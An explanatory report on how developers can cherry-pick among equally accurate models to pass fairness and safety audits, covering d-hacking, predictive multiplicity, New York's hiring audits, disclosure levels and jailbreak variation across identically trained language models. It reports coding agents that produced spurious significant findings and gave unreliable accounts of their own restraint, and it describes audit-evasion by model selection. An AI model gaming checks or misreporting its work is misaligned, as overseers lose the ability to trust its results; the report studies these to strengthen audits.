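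Each new split changes both the people used to train the model and the people used to test it. A low disparity can therefore mean a fairer model or a luckier test set, and the experiment can't show which because it didn't test the ten models on a common set of new applicants. As a rough calculation, if half of the 200 people in a German Credit test set are women and the model approves 70% of everybody, sampling error alone gives the measured gap a standard deviation of about 6.5 points. A model with a true gap of 8 points would then show a gap below 0.8 points on about one split in twenty, and a developer with ten splits would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding such a result. The 0.80% is therefore weak evidence of fairness. Logistic regression's last place on that dataset is also weak evidence, because the four averages lie within 1.1 points of each other.

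In the mortgage data, by contrast, luck in the test set hardly explains the best result for logistic regression. The disparity on that split was 13 points below the model's average, whereas sampling error should be about 3 points with about 550 people in each test set and an approval rate of, say, 85%. Some of the ten logistic regressions were therefore probably much fairer than others. A developer who deployed the fairest one might have benefited applicants, but a developer who reported its score and then deployed another logistic regression, retrained on all the data, would have no reason to expect the same disparity.

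More elaborate models and training methods did not remove the problem. On the mortgage data, one of four neural networks had the lowest disparity on one split but the highest on average. When Black, Gillis and Hall tried a training method designed to protect small subgroups, logistic regression had a disparity below 1% on the first of five German Credit splits but 9.85% on average, the worst of the four.

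A developer can also choose where to test. Black, Gillis and Hall trained and tested mortgage models on data from Suffolk County, which contains Boston, then applied them to more rural parts of the region. Disparity rose for all four types of model, and for logistic regression it went from 8.7% to 30.6%. The random forest was the fairest in Suffolk County, at 1.0%, but the support vector machine did better than it in the more rural areas. All four types of income model also became less fair when moved from California to Tennessee. For a language model, the equivalent is the choice of prompts, since good behaviour on short English questions may not carry over to long tasks in which the model operates software.

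Black, Gillis and Hall say developers should at least test fairness as they already test accuracy, by repeating the test over many data splits and reporting confidence intervals. They note that American courts have long required plaintiffs to show that a disparity is too large to be chance, and argue that a firm claiming to be fair should have to meet the same standard. They also suggest that regulators test models on hypothetical applicants the developer has never seen, much as bank supervisors run stress tests, so the developer could not choose the split. The regulator would have to replace the applicants periodically, because developers who keep submitting models can eventually fit them to the test even without seeing it.

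### Changing the measure, or showing every measure

Fairness hacking, by contrast, keeps the model fixed and varies the metric or the groups. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants awaiting trial, shows how much the metric matters. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were more likely than white defendants who did not reoffend to have received a medium or high score. The tool's maker, Northpointe, replied that any given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool generally can't satisfy both standards. A company free to choose between the two measures after seeing the results can report the more favourable one, though *Fairness Hacking* does not accuse either side of the COMPAS dispute of bad faith.

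The Bonferroni correction, a standard remedy for p-hacking, can help a company hide a disparity in a fairness audit. It divides the significance threshold by the number of tests to make chance findings less likely, but a company under audit generally hopes to find nothing significant. Suppose the gap between men and women has a p-value of 0.01, which is significant at the usual 5% level. If the company also tests nine irrelevant attributes and applies the correction, the threshold falls to 0.5% and the gap is no longer significant.

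Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024), in *One Model Many Scores*, propose multiverse analysis, a method from psychology. The analyst lists the choices a developer could reasonably have made differently, runs every combination, and reports the whole distribution of results instead of one. The paper applies it to a model that predicts which low-income Americans have public health insurance. Nine design choices, such as whether to leave race out of the inputs, how to group incomes and which of four model types to use, combine into 61,440 designs. Three more choices affect only the evaluation: which racial groups to compare, whether to leave some of them out, and which part of the population to test on. These give 28 ways of scoring each model, or 1,720,320 scores in all.

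The fairness measure was the equalised odds difference, which is the larger of two gaps between racial groups: the gap in the share of insured people the model correctly identifies, and the gap in the share of uninsured people it wrongly labels as insured. Scores across the designs covered the whole range from 0, which is perfect, to 1, the worst possible, and their correlation with accuracy was only 0.19. Two choices that few readers of an audit report would think to question accounted for most of the variation in fairness. The most influential was whether the developer had balanced the training and test sets by race, by insurance status, by both or by neither, which accounted for 37.5% on its own. Its interaction with the second choice, the cut-off for a positive answer, accounted for another 31%.

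Changing only the evaluation method had an even greater effect. For 94.5% of the models, the most and least favourable of the 28 methods gave scores at least 0.9 apart. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 by the standard method and a perfect 0 by another. Small groups probably explain much of this. The standard method compares nine racial categories and takes the largest difference between any two, and the smallest category made up 0.01% of the data. If the test set contains only one or two people from that category, their rate can be 0% or 100%, which pushes the score towards 1. Merging all minorities into one group removes this noise, but it can conceal real mistreatment of a particular minority.

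An auditor with the full distribution of scores can see where the submitted score falls, and can ask for reasons if it is at the favourable end. Simson and colleagues could identify the choices that mattered most from a random 1% of the grid, about 600 models. Training that many large language models for an audit is impractical, so the part of the method that varies model design works poorly for them. Varying the evaluation takes much less compute. An auditor can score one language model with several prompt wordings, grading rules and numbers of attempts, and report the range. This can expose a favourable choice of test, but not a favourable choice of model, because the auditor never tests the rejected models.

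### When the law asks for a search

The advice against searching for a low disparity conflicts with a legal argument that firms should do so. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) bases this argument on multiplicity. If a model must misjudge one person in ten, then ten equally accurate models can each misjudge a different person, and which people they misjudge affects the gap between groups. The paper concludes that when a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate and less discriminatory one almost always exists.

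In American disparate-impact cases, once the defendant has shown a business need, the plaintiff normally has to identify a less discriminatory alternative. Black, Koepke and colleagues would shift part of that burden to the defendant. To justify a model, the defendant would have to show that it made a reasonable search for alternatives before deployment. They argue that rejected applicants have neither the data nor the computing power to search, whereas the developer compares candidate models anyway. No court had ruled on such a duty when they wrote.

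Emily Black co-wrote both this article and *D-Hacking*, and the two positions are compatible, since *D-Hacking* also endorses using multiplicity to reduce disparities. The problem arises when a firm treats the selected model's score in the search as an estimate of how that model will perform. A firm can follow both articles by searching on one set of data and measuring the selected model on data not used in the search.

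The remaining objection is that such a search could go on forever. Black, Koepke and colleagues answer that the law often asks for reasonable efforts, and that firms should document their search and justify when they stopped. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, turn this into a stopping rule. The developer divides the cost of training one more model by the value it places on reducing disparity, which gives the smallest expected improvement that justifies another model. Training continues until the expected improvement is certainly, or almost certainly, below that threshold.

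The expected improvement is the chance that the next model beats the best so far, multiplied by the average margin if it does. Neither is known, but both have limits. Disparity can't fall below zero, so the margin can't exceed the best disparity found so far, u. For the chance, Hays and colleagues prove a bound that depends only on the number of models trained, t, and an accepted probability of error, δ. Together, for two or more models, they give

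expected improvement ≤ u × [1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))]

Suppose the best disparity so far is 8 points and δ is 5%. The bound is 3.5 points after 10 models, 0.59 after 100, and 0.08 after 1,000. A developer with a threshold of half a point would stop at the 122nd model if no model had a disparity below 8 points. The bound is conservative because it has to hold throughout the search, which lets the developer look at the results after each model and decide whether to continue without invalidating the guarantee.

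Hays and colleagues tested the rule on income, employment and mortgage data with three types of model. Disparity between white and non-white people often varied by about 20 points among models whose accuracy varied by less than 5 points. After about 60 models, the expected gain from training one more was only hundredths of a percentage point. A developer following the rule generally trained tens more models than one with perfect knowledge would have, and the excess was larger with logistic regression and on the mortgage data. Each model cost about $0.00004 to train. Lenders' own models use far more data, which makes them more expensive and probably less variable, but a firm using small models like these could hardly argue that training more of them costs too much.

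The guarantee covers only the expected benefit of training one more model with the same procedure. It assumes that the developer fixed that procedure in advance and that every model is an independent draw from it, so it doesn't apply to developers who adjust training in response to earlier results, as most do. It also doesn't rule out that different data or inputs would give a much fairer model, and the rule doesn't certify that the chosen model's disparity is as low as it looked during the search. The rule would certify almost nothing for somebody training large language models, because after three runs the bound on the chance that a fourth would be better is still 84%.

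Suppose two lenders each give a regulator a log of 122 models, and both used the same accuracy requirement and stopped at the right point. One fixed the training procedure and the data before it began. The other ran the whole search six times with different data and submitted only the log that ended with the smallest disparity. Both logs satisfy the formula, and the regulator cannot tell from them that the second lender ran five other searches. The regulator could measure both chosen models on fresh applicants, where the second lender's disparity should on average increase more. It could also ask for proof that the plan was made before the results were known, which is the purpose of pre-registration.

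One kind of self-serving search leaves evidence in the log, provided the lender keeps the log honestly. A lender that must keep the model with the smallest disparity has no choice left once the search is over. But if the rule allows any model with a disparity below 10 points, and thirty qualify, the lender can still pick the most profitable of them, whatever makes it profitable. A regulator can check whether the deployed model has the smallest disparity in the log and, if it doesn't, ask the lender why it chose that model.

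### New York's hiring audits

New York City has required fairness audits of some hiring software since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an employer may use an automated tool to choose or score candidates only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, explain the central figure, the impact ratio:

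impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. For a tool that only gives scores, the audit uses the share of each group that scored above the median. Federal guidelines generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer with a ratio of 0.5 can publish it and keep using the tool.

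The ratio can make a tool look fairer than it is. Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and when Gerchick and colleagues allowed for the missing data, they found that tools could often violate the 0.8 guideline. Suppose that in the example another 40 applicants left their sex blank and none of them advanced. If all 40 were women, the selection rate for women would be 40/140 and the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.57. The median is also a weak test, because an employer who interviews only the top tenth of candidates can have a balanced top half and a very unbalanced interview list. The published figures cover only the tool that the auditor examined, so a vendor who built twenty versions and kept the one with the best ratio would publish the same kind of summary as a vendor who built one.

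Most employers published nothing. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their software, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or its tool was out of scope. The study calls this null compliance. Gerchick and colleagues searched for over a year and found 116 audits, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, although over 98% of those companies use applicant-tracking software, according to an industry report.

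In the 13 distinct reports collected for *Null Compliance*, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. The tools may be that fair, or employers with worse ratios may have decided that the law didn't apply to them and published no results. Employers who do this don't need to search for a model that scores well. The same would be true of safety audits of language models under any rule that let developers decide which of their models it covered.

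State auditors have since found that the city did little to close the gap. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", as the law firm DLA Piper reported in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the responsible department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the department reviewed the audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same 32. The department had received two complaints in two years, which is not surprising because applicants who don't know that software screened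 them have no reason to complain.

The city agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including more proactive reviews. In November 2026 another law firm, WilmerHale, told clients in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) to expect more aggressive enforcement across the department's work, supported by more money and staff.

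## The 2026 experiments on cherry-picked models and disclosure rules

Fairness audits like New York's compare averages for whole groups. But a lender, an insurer or a party to a lawsuit may care about a single case, and equally good models often disagree about individual cases. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, published in November 2026, Chou and colleagues tested how often someone could get the decision they wanted about a given person by choosing among good models. They also worked out which disclosure rules would expose this kind of selection.

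The method is soft manipulation, in which the interested party trains many models, making only choices an expert would accept, and keeps one that produces the desired output.

### Reversing one person's decision

The experiments used three datasets familiar from the fairness studies (Adult Income, COMPAS and German Credit) and a fourth, HELOC. HELOC covers about 10,000 applicants for home-equity loans and records whether they fell at least 90 days behind on a payment.

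Chou and colleagues first ran an ordinary model search to establish what an honest analyst would have chosen. They used six families of model: three kinds of boosted trees, random forests, simple neural networks and TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data. For each of the first five families, they drew 30 random combinations of data processing, hyperparameters and seed. They scored each model with four versions of its probabilities, one raw and three calibrated, meaning adjusted to match how often the predicted event happens. This gave 600 candidates, and they added one fit for every setting of TabPFN.

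The winner, called the reference model, was the candidate with the lowest Brier score on validation data. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. If a model gives an applicant an 80% chance of repaying and the applicant repays, the squared difference is (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04.

The interested party searched a larger pool, with 450 combinations per family instead of 30, three seeds for each TabPFN setting, and 100 models that differed from a family's best only in their seed. This made 2,398 to 2,782 fits per dataset, or about 9,400 to 9,800 candidates including the calibrated versions.

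The main result is reach, the share of people in the test set for whom at least one candidate model in the Rashomon set gives the opposite decision to the reference model. The Rashomon set is defined here by the Brier score.

| Dataset | Reach at 0.1% tolerance | Reach at 1% | Reach at 1%, several measures checked | Reach at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 0% | 12.8% | 9.3% | 61.9% |
| COMPAS | 25.4% | 38.4% | 22.9% | 75.8% |
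| Adult Income | 1.7% | 4.6% | 3.4% | 18.3% |
| German Credit | 41.5% | 48.5% | 35.0% | 68.5% |

Only 26 candidate models qualified on German Credit at a tolerance of 1%, but between them they reversed the decisions on 97 of the 200 test applicants. These reversals are repeatable, because a credit model that rejects an applicant will reject the same applicant every time, whereas the lucky audit scores that d-hacking produces tend to get worse on new data.

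The German Credit figures need some caution because 200 validation cases are too few to measure a 1% difference. A model that gave every applicant a 30% chance of being a bad risk, which is the overall rate, would have a Brier score of 0.21 with a standard error of about 0.013, or 6% of the score. Comparing two models on the same people is more precise, but some of the 26 models may still be worse than the reference model, and an auditor with the same 200 cases couldn't tell which.

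The fourth column of the table shows the results when candidates also had to do well on four other measures: AUC (the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one), two calibration measures, and the impact ratio reported in New York's hiring audits. These requirements reduced reach by about a quarter to two-fifths. On HELOC and Adult Income, the AUC check accounted for nearly all of the fall. On German Credit, the calibration checks mattered most, and without them reach would have been 9.5 points higher.

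The fairness check was lenient. A candidate failed only if its impact ratio was significantly worse than the reference model's, so if the reference model had a poor ratio, equally poor candidates would have passed. HELOC has no data on protected groups, so the experiments on it included no fairness check. A stricter audit might have reduced reach further.

Calibration also gives developers a convenient way to select a model, since it is routine, takes little work, and turns one trained model into several candidates. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability* (Cavus, 2026) studied its effect on disagreement among up to 20 models on each of nine credit datasets. Calibration reduced disagreement where the original probabilities were poor. On two small datasets with good original probabilities, one of them German Credit, it made the probabilities worse and increased disagreement. According to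 Cavus, 200 to 264 cases are too few to fit the adjustment, so it follows noise and pushes people near the 50% threshold to the other side.

Cavus presents this as a weakness that a manipulator could exploit, but did not test deliberate steering. The paper also wrongly cites Chou and colleagues as support, reporting that adding calibration checks raised reach on German Credit by 9.5 points, when the increase came from dropping them. Its more useful finding is that the models almost never disagreed about a person when their average confidence was above 90%. Near the threshold, 50% to 80% of them could contradict the best model, so selection mostly affects borderline cases.

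### Why one model can't reverse them all

Chou and colleagues looked for a suitable model separately for each person, and different people may need different models. A reach of 38.4% therefore does not mean that a single model reverses 38.4% of decisions.

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defined two measures, ambiguity and discrepancy. Ambiguity is the share of people whose decision at least one competing model reverses. Discrepancy is the largest share that any one competing model reverses. Reach is ambiguity measured over the models that a search found. On COMPAS data, among linear models within one percentage point of the best accuracy, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%.

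The smallest example has 100 people in four groups of 25. Each of four equally accurate models misjudges everyone in a different group. Any two models disagree about 50 people, so discrepancy is 50%. Ambiguity is 100% because the decision on every person depends on which model is used.

Discrepancy has an upper limit that doesn't apply to reach. When two models give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them must be wrong, so they can't disagree more often than the sum of their error rates. Two models that are each wrong 15% of the time can disagree about at most 30% of people.

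A company that wants to win a dispute with one customer needs only one model that decides that customer's case its way, and reach measures its chances fairly well. But a lender that wants to reject thousands of unprofitable but creditworthy applicants needs a single model that rejects most of them, and the experiment gives no figure for the chance of finding one. Reach also counts reversals in both directions, while the lender would want only those from approval to rejection.

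### The wildfire estimate

An interested party may instead want to change an overall estimate, which takes only one model. Chou and colleagues tested this with an estimate of how much climate change has raised the risk of extreme wildfire growth in California. Courts can use such estimates to decide what a company owes for its emissions.

The data cover 17,910 fire days from 2003 to 2020. On 380 of them, or 2.12%, a fire grew by more than 10,000 acres. A model learns from the weather, vegetation and terrain of those days how likely extreme growth was. It then predicts the risk for the same days with temperature and dryness set to pre-industrial levels. The result is the fraction of attributable risk:

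FAR = 1 − p₁/p₀

Here p₁ is the average predicted risk in the pre-industrial climate and p₀ is the observed rate of 2.12%. Under the reference model, p₁ is about 1.44%, which gives a FAR of 0.32, so climate change accounts for about a third of the present risk.

Among 3,200 candidates, those within 1% of the reference model's Brier score gave estimates from −0.11 to 0.48. The lowest estimate implies that climate change made extreme fires rarer. When candidates also had to pass checks on AUC and calibration, the range shrank to 0.01–0.32. The reference model's estimate is at the top of this narrower range, so a plaintiff would gain nothing by searching for another model, while a defendant could still reduce the estimate almost to zero.

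One reason the extra checks helped may be that the FAR compares the model's predictions for one climate with observations from the other. A model that overstates every risk by 10% therefore lowers the FAR from 0.32 to 0.25 through its own error alone, and one of the calibration checks limits that error.

Chou and colleagues relaxed the AUC check for the wildfire dataset because the rule from the other experiments would have excluded every model, including the reference model. They had a good reason and stated it openly, but an interested party could make the same kind of adjustment after seeing which models failed.

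A year earlier, *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution* (Chou, Zeger and Huynh, 2025) compared six models on the same fires without trying to steer the result. For single days of extreme growth, the models disagreed two times out of three about whether climate change had raised or lowered the risk. But they all agreed on the direction of the overall effect, and the highest overall risk ratio was only 1.18 times the lowest. The paper therefore recommended overall estimates as more robust. In the 2026 search, the highest overall ratio was about 2.1 times the lowest. Averaging over many cases protects an estimate fairly well against accidental differences between models, but much less well against someone who searches thousands of models for a particular answer.

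Single days were even easier to manipulate. At least one candidate reversed the direction of the effect on 89% of the extreme days, and on 72% with the extra checks. Courts often ask whether climate change was more likely than not responsible for an event, which corresponds to a FAR above 0.5. At least one candidate exceeded that threshold on 69% of the extreme days, and on 36% with the extra checks.

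### Letting a second model settle the dispute

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, proposed a procedure, now known as Reconcile, for trying to find out which of two good models is right when they disagree about somebody. Nobody can observe one person's true probability of defaulting, because the person either defaults or doesn't. But we can observe the default rate in a large group, and two models that disagree about many people also disagree about the average for some large group.

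The procedure puts people in one group if the first model gives them a clearly higher probability than the second does, and in another if it gives them a clearly lower one. Suppose the first group makes up a tenth of the population, and the models predict average default rates of 60% and 40% for it. If 45% of the group defaulted, the first model is further off, so the procedure lowers its predictions for the whole group by 15 points. This reduces the model's average squared error by 0.15², or 0.0225, in the group and by 0.00225 in the whole population. The procedure then repeats with the next group. Each correction reduces one model's error by at least a minimum amount, and errors can't fall below zero, so the process must end, with the models nearly agreeing about nearly everyone.

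This works well when it is used in good faith. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) applied it to pairs of similarly accurate models on five datasets, including COMPAS, Adult Income and German Credit, and the two models in each pair ended up almost identical.

Chou and colleagues tested the correction procedure against a manipulator. For each person, they paired the reference model with the candidate that reversed its decision with a probability furthest from 50%. For comparison, they calculated the expected result with a partner chosen at random from the Rashomon set. They counted a case as reversed if both corrected models gave the opposite of the reference model's original decision, and as disputed if the two still disagreed.

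| Dataset | Reversed, chosen partner | Reversed, random partner | Disputed, chosen partner | Disputed, random partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 6.5% | 1.1% | 18.8% | 8.5% |
| COMPAS | 31.0% | 7.5% | 15.0% | 6.9% |
| Adult Income | 8.6% | 1.3% | 71.1% | 16.2% |
| German Credit | 41.9% | 19.9% | 7.7% | 3.8% |

The manipulator's decision prevailed two to seven times as often as a random partner's. Part of this gap is unrelated to Reconcile, because many random partners agreed with the reference model about the person from the start, leaving no decision to reverse. Chou and colleagues included these partners on purpose, since finding a model that disagrees is part of the manipulator's advantage. The ratios therefore don't measure how much better a chosen partner withstands correction than another partner that also disagreed.

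The chosen partner probably does withstand Reconcile better, because Reconcile corrects groups by their average error. If the reference model gives an applicant a 45% chance of default and the partner gives 80%, a 15-point correction still leaves the partner at 65%, well above the threshold. The same correction would move a partner from 55% to 40%, below the threshold. The stopping rule also allows some conflicting decisions to remain. In this experiment, the procedure could stop once no more than 2% of validation predictions differed by more than five points. Predictions of 49% and 51% therefore count as agreeing, although one model approves the applicant and the other doesn't.

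The exact percentages are less reliable than the direction. Chou and colleagues describe them as averages over everyone in the test set, but that seems inconsistent with the Adult Income result, where 71.1% of decisions are in dispute here but the main experiment could reverse only 4.6%. On German Credit, Reconcile had only 100 people to learn the true rates from.

Roth and colleagues had already raised the underlying difficulty with the example of Kasey, an imagined man among the 1% of people about whom two reconciled models still disagree. They answer that such people are rare enough for an institution to send their cases to a panel of experts or give them the benefit of the doubt. That works if people end up in the 1% by accident, but a manipulator starts with Kasey and looks for a model that puts him there. Giving people the benefit of the doubt could even invite manipulation, because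 an applicant who can afford a data scientist could produce a model that creates the doubt.

Combining more models doesn't prevent cherry-picking if an interested party picks them. Chou, Zeger and Huynh pointed out that a party to a lawsuit can average only favourable models, which makes the average another candidate model to choose from.

### What each level of disclosure reveals

Chou and colleagues set out four levels of disclosure and asked whether soft manipulation, or cherry-picking a model, would pass at each. At the first level, the auditor receives documentation and the model's outputs. Cherry-picking passes because a phrase like "model search" describes it accurately. At the second, the auditor can also query the model, and cherry-picking still passes because the chosen model answers consistently. At the third, the auditor also gets the training data and code, but cherry-picking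 passes again because rerunning the training produces the same model. At the fourth, the developer has also registered its search plan in advance, so the auditor can check whether the plan would have selected the submitted model. Editing a finished model's weights directly can reverse almost any single decision, but it fails at the third level.

Nobody tested this argument on auditors. It assumes that developers avoid outright lies, which can bring heavy penalties, but are willing to be vague. If so, an auditor might expose a good deal of selection without a registered plan by asking how many models the developer trained and why it kept this one. A developer who won't lie has to answer or visibly evade the question. Registration is still stronger, since the auditor doesn't have to think of the question or rely on the developer's memory of the search.

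The closest test with real reviewers concerns scientific analyses instead of deployed models. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents a dataset, a question and a prior belief, such as that immigration weakens support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and reported one. Agents with opposite beliefs tended to report opposite results, although nobody had told them to aim for a particular result. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports (86%). Reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics examined 40 of the reports, with three reviewers per report. For 31 of those 40, at least two of the three reviewers found no major error.

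The reviewers saw a summary about as detailed as a published paper, which matches the lowest level of disclosure. They were asked to look for serious mistakes, which a selected analysis need not contain. The result therefore supports the first step of Chou and colleagues' argument, but it provides no evidence about auditors who have the code and data or who are looking for selection.

Miao and colleagues also offer a way to detect selection without a registered plan. AI agents run many plausible analyses of the same data, and the m-value is the share of those analyses that give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. When the researchers applied this to an earlier study in which human teams had analysed the immigration data, 13.5% of the human results fell in the most extreme 5%. An auditor with a lender's data could similarly train a few hundred reasonable models and count how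 many approve an applicant the lender rejected. If almost all of them do, the auditor has grounds for suspicion but not proof, because an honest lender will sometimes end up with an unusual model by chance.

### When an AI agent does the searching

A company might select models without anyone there intending to. Chou and colleagues warn that coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs, could do this while pursuing a user's goal. They did not test this, but Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) tested something similar in *Inference After Coding Agents*. They gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant effect between 54% and 98% of the time, compared with the 5% expected from a sound test.

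The request encouraged a search, so these rates don't show how often agents select under neutral instructions. But an agent's account of its restraint may not be reliable. In a reanalysis of real data on immigration and welfare, one agent explicitly tried to limit its search but was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again on samples where the result was significant.

That last figure comes from a technique that could help auditors. An agent, unlike a human analyst, can be reset and run again, so Gunsilius and colleagues rerun it on many subsamples of the data and check whether it returns to the same analysis more often when the result looks good. In simulations, correcting for this tendency brought the rate of false findings back to nearly 5%. If a developer delegates its model search to an agent, an auditor with the agent, the instructions and the data could in principle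 replay the search, including the part that produced the rejected models. The method works only if nobody changed the instructions after seeing results. It would not detect a developer who ran the agent ten times with different instructions and disclosed only the last run.

### What existing rules require

To find out what level of disclosure the law requires, Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards, and 11 court rulings. They used a language model to help find these documents, then read and classified them. The rules come mainly from the United States and Europe and cover ten settings, including insurance, hiring, credit, DNA analysis, expert evidence, and bail and sentencing.

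Every setting requires some documentation. In most, a regulator or court can ask to query the model, and can often obtain the code or training data too. No setting requires a developer to register its search in advance, though some researchers do so voluntarily for academic studies.

Idaho's law on pretrial risk tools is among the most demanding because it guarantees access to both the model and its training data, but even this access would not reveal whether a developer had cherry-picked the model. For high-risk systems, the European Union's AI Act guarantees access to documentation, and to the model and training data on request or in some cases. The access allowed in court cases varies widely. In New Jersey's *State v. Pickett*, the defence obtained the source code of software that had analysed DNA evidence, but in Wisconsin's *State v. Loomis*, which concerned a risk score used in sentencing,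 access was limited to documentation.

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, but the technical standards that will define how to measure accuracy were still unfinished in early 2026, so Europe could still require more of providers. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) argues that comparably accurate models can't make a meaningful decision about a person if their predictions for that person differ widely. A standard based on this view would make providers measure such disagreement. This would reveal many of the borderline decisions that a manipulator could reverse, as long as the provider didn't choose which models to compare.

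### From credit decisions to safety audits

The review covers ten settings, none of which is safety testing of large language models. Chou and colleagues did not use large language models in their experiments either, and they say that language models may behave differently.

Their argument about disclosure carries over best because it doesn't depend on the type of model. An auditor might not even be able to reproduce a submitted large language model, since two training runs with the same seed can produce different models.

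The reach figures don't transfer well to safety audits, which usually estimate a rate over many prompts, whereas reach concerns one decision at a time. A comparable figure for language models would be the share of harmful requests that the reference model refuses but at least one equally capable candidate carries out. If the pattern in the credit data holds, these would mostly be borderline requests, and a developer would have trouble finding a candidate that helps with something nearly all the others firmly refuse. This is a guess by analogy, because a refusal isn't decided by comparing a probability with a threshold, as a loan decision is.

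The wildfire estimate is a closer parallel to a safety audit. It is a single number about many cases, and it depends on predictions for a pre-industrial climate in which nobody recorded any fires. Models that give similar results for the present can differ about that climate, and there are no observations to test them against. Safety auditors have a similar problem when they test a model in a few hundred artificial situations to learn what it will do in others that they can't reproduce. Extra checks on the present narrowed the range of wildfire estimates considerably, but a defendant could still choose a model that brought the figure close to zero.

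The number of models required weakens the comparison with large language models. Only 0.3% to 2.9% of the candidates in the larger pools came within 1% of the reference model, so the manipulator needed to fit thousands of models, each of which took little compute, to have a few dozen to choose from. No one can train thousands of large language models for this purpose. But a developer could search more efficiently. The pools consisted mostly of random settings, many of them bad, while a developer who repeats a recipe that already works, changing only the seed, should find that most of the resulting models are about equally capable. That developer would need far fewer runs, but would benefit only if the resulting models also differed in how safely they behave.

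## How much safety behaviour varies between identically trained language models

Developers usually make a language model in two stages. Pretraining produces a base model by teaching it to predict text from a huge collection of documents. In post-training, the model learns how to follow instructions and which requests to refuse, using example conversations and comparisons of better and worse responses. Producing more candidate models by repeating only post-training costs less than repeating both stages. Whether those candidates vary enough to give a developer a useful choice depends on which stage produces the differences in safety behaviour.

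*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, October 2026) is the most direct test so far. Chang and colleagues started with 75 base models from DataDecide, a public collection. The models cover 25 data recipes, or ways of choosing and filtering the pretraining text, with three pretraining runs per recipe that differ only in their random seed. Each base model received the same post-training twice, with two seeds that changed only the order of the examples. The researchers sent each of the 150 resulting models 3,212 jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals, and collected 20 responses to each. A separate judge model classified each of the roughly 9.6 million responses as a refusal or not. All 150 models have one billion parameters (weights), which is tiny by current standards.

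### Which prompts break a model

Each model has a non-refusal rate for every prompt, for example 0.25 if five of its 20 responses were not refusals. Chang and colleagues measured how closely two models' rates rise and fall together across the prompts. With only 20 responses per prompt, chance makes even identical models differ slightly, so they corrected the measured correlation r:

corrected correlation = r / √(R_a × R_b)

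R_a and R_b are the reliabilities of the two models' rates, estimated by comparing one half of each model's responses with the other half. For two post-trained copies of one base model, r was typically 0.930 and the reliabilities were about 0.945, which gives 0.984.

The table also shows how often a jailbreak that works on one model at least nine times in ten does so on the other.

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Reliable jailbreak carries over |
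|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| Only the pretraining data | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither | 0.779 | 58.7% |

Changing the post-training seed leaves a model's pattern of failures almost unchanged, while repeating pretraining on the same data changes it nearly as much as using different data. In all 25 recipes, the post-training seed had the smallest effect and different data the largest. Many of the prompts came from 91 reusable attack templates. The template that worked best on one model was also the best on a second model in 67% of pairs when the second had a new post-training seed, but in only 27% when it came from a new pretraining run. An auditor who finds one candidate's worst weakness may therefore know little about the next candidate's.

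But models with a correlation of 0.811 still have a lot in common. Two pretraining runs on the same data showed complete reversals, where one model fails at least nine times in ten and the other at most once in ten, on 0.21% of prompts, or about seven prompts per pair. For two copies of one run, there was one reversal in 240,825 comparisons. Even with twenty complete pretraining runs, a developer could expect to completely reverse its first model's behaviour on at most 4% of the prompts (19 × 0.21%). As in the credit data, selection would mostly change borderline cases.

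About half of the difference in failures between runs seems to come from one internal signal. Chang and colleagues measured how strongly each prompt activated an internal direction associated with refusal. When they replaced one model's values with those of a model from another run, the two models' failures became more alike, closing 49% of the gap to the similarity between two copies of one run. They tested 12 pairs of models, all from a single data recipe.

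The pattern of a model's failures can also identify the pretraining run it came from. Chang and colleagues used one post-trained copy of each of the 75 pretraining runs as a reference and matched the other copy to the right run every time. In 98% of attempts, 50 random prompts were enough. An auditor could use this method to detect substitution if the deployed model comes from a different pretraining run than the audited one. The method is weaker if the developer has also changed the safety training data, since 50 prompts then identified the run only 14% of the time. Like other tests for substitution, it can't reveal selection.

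### How often a model breaks

An audit with a pass mark depends on the average non-refusal rate, which can change even if the pattern across prompts doesn't. If a new seed made a model fail to refuse 4 percentage points more often on every prompt, the correlation between its per-prompt rates and the old model's would still be 1.

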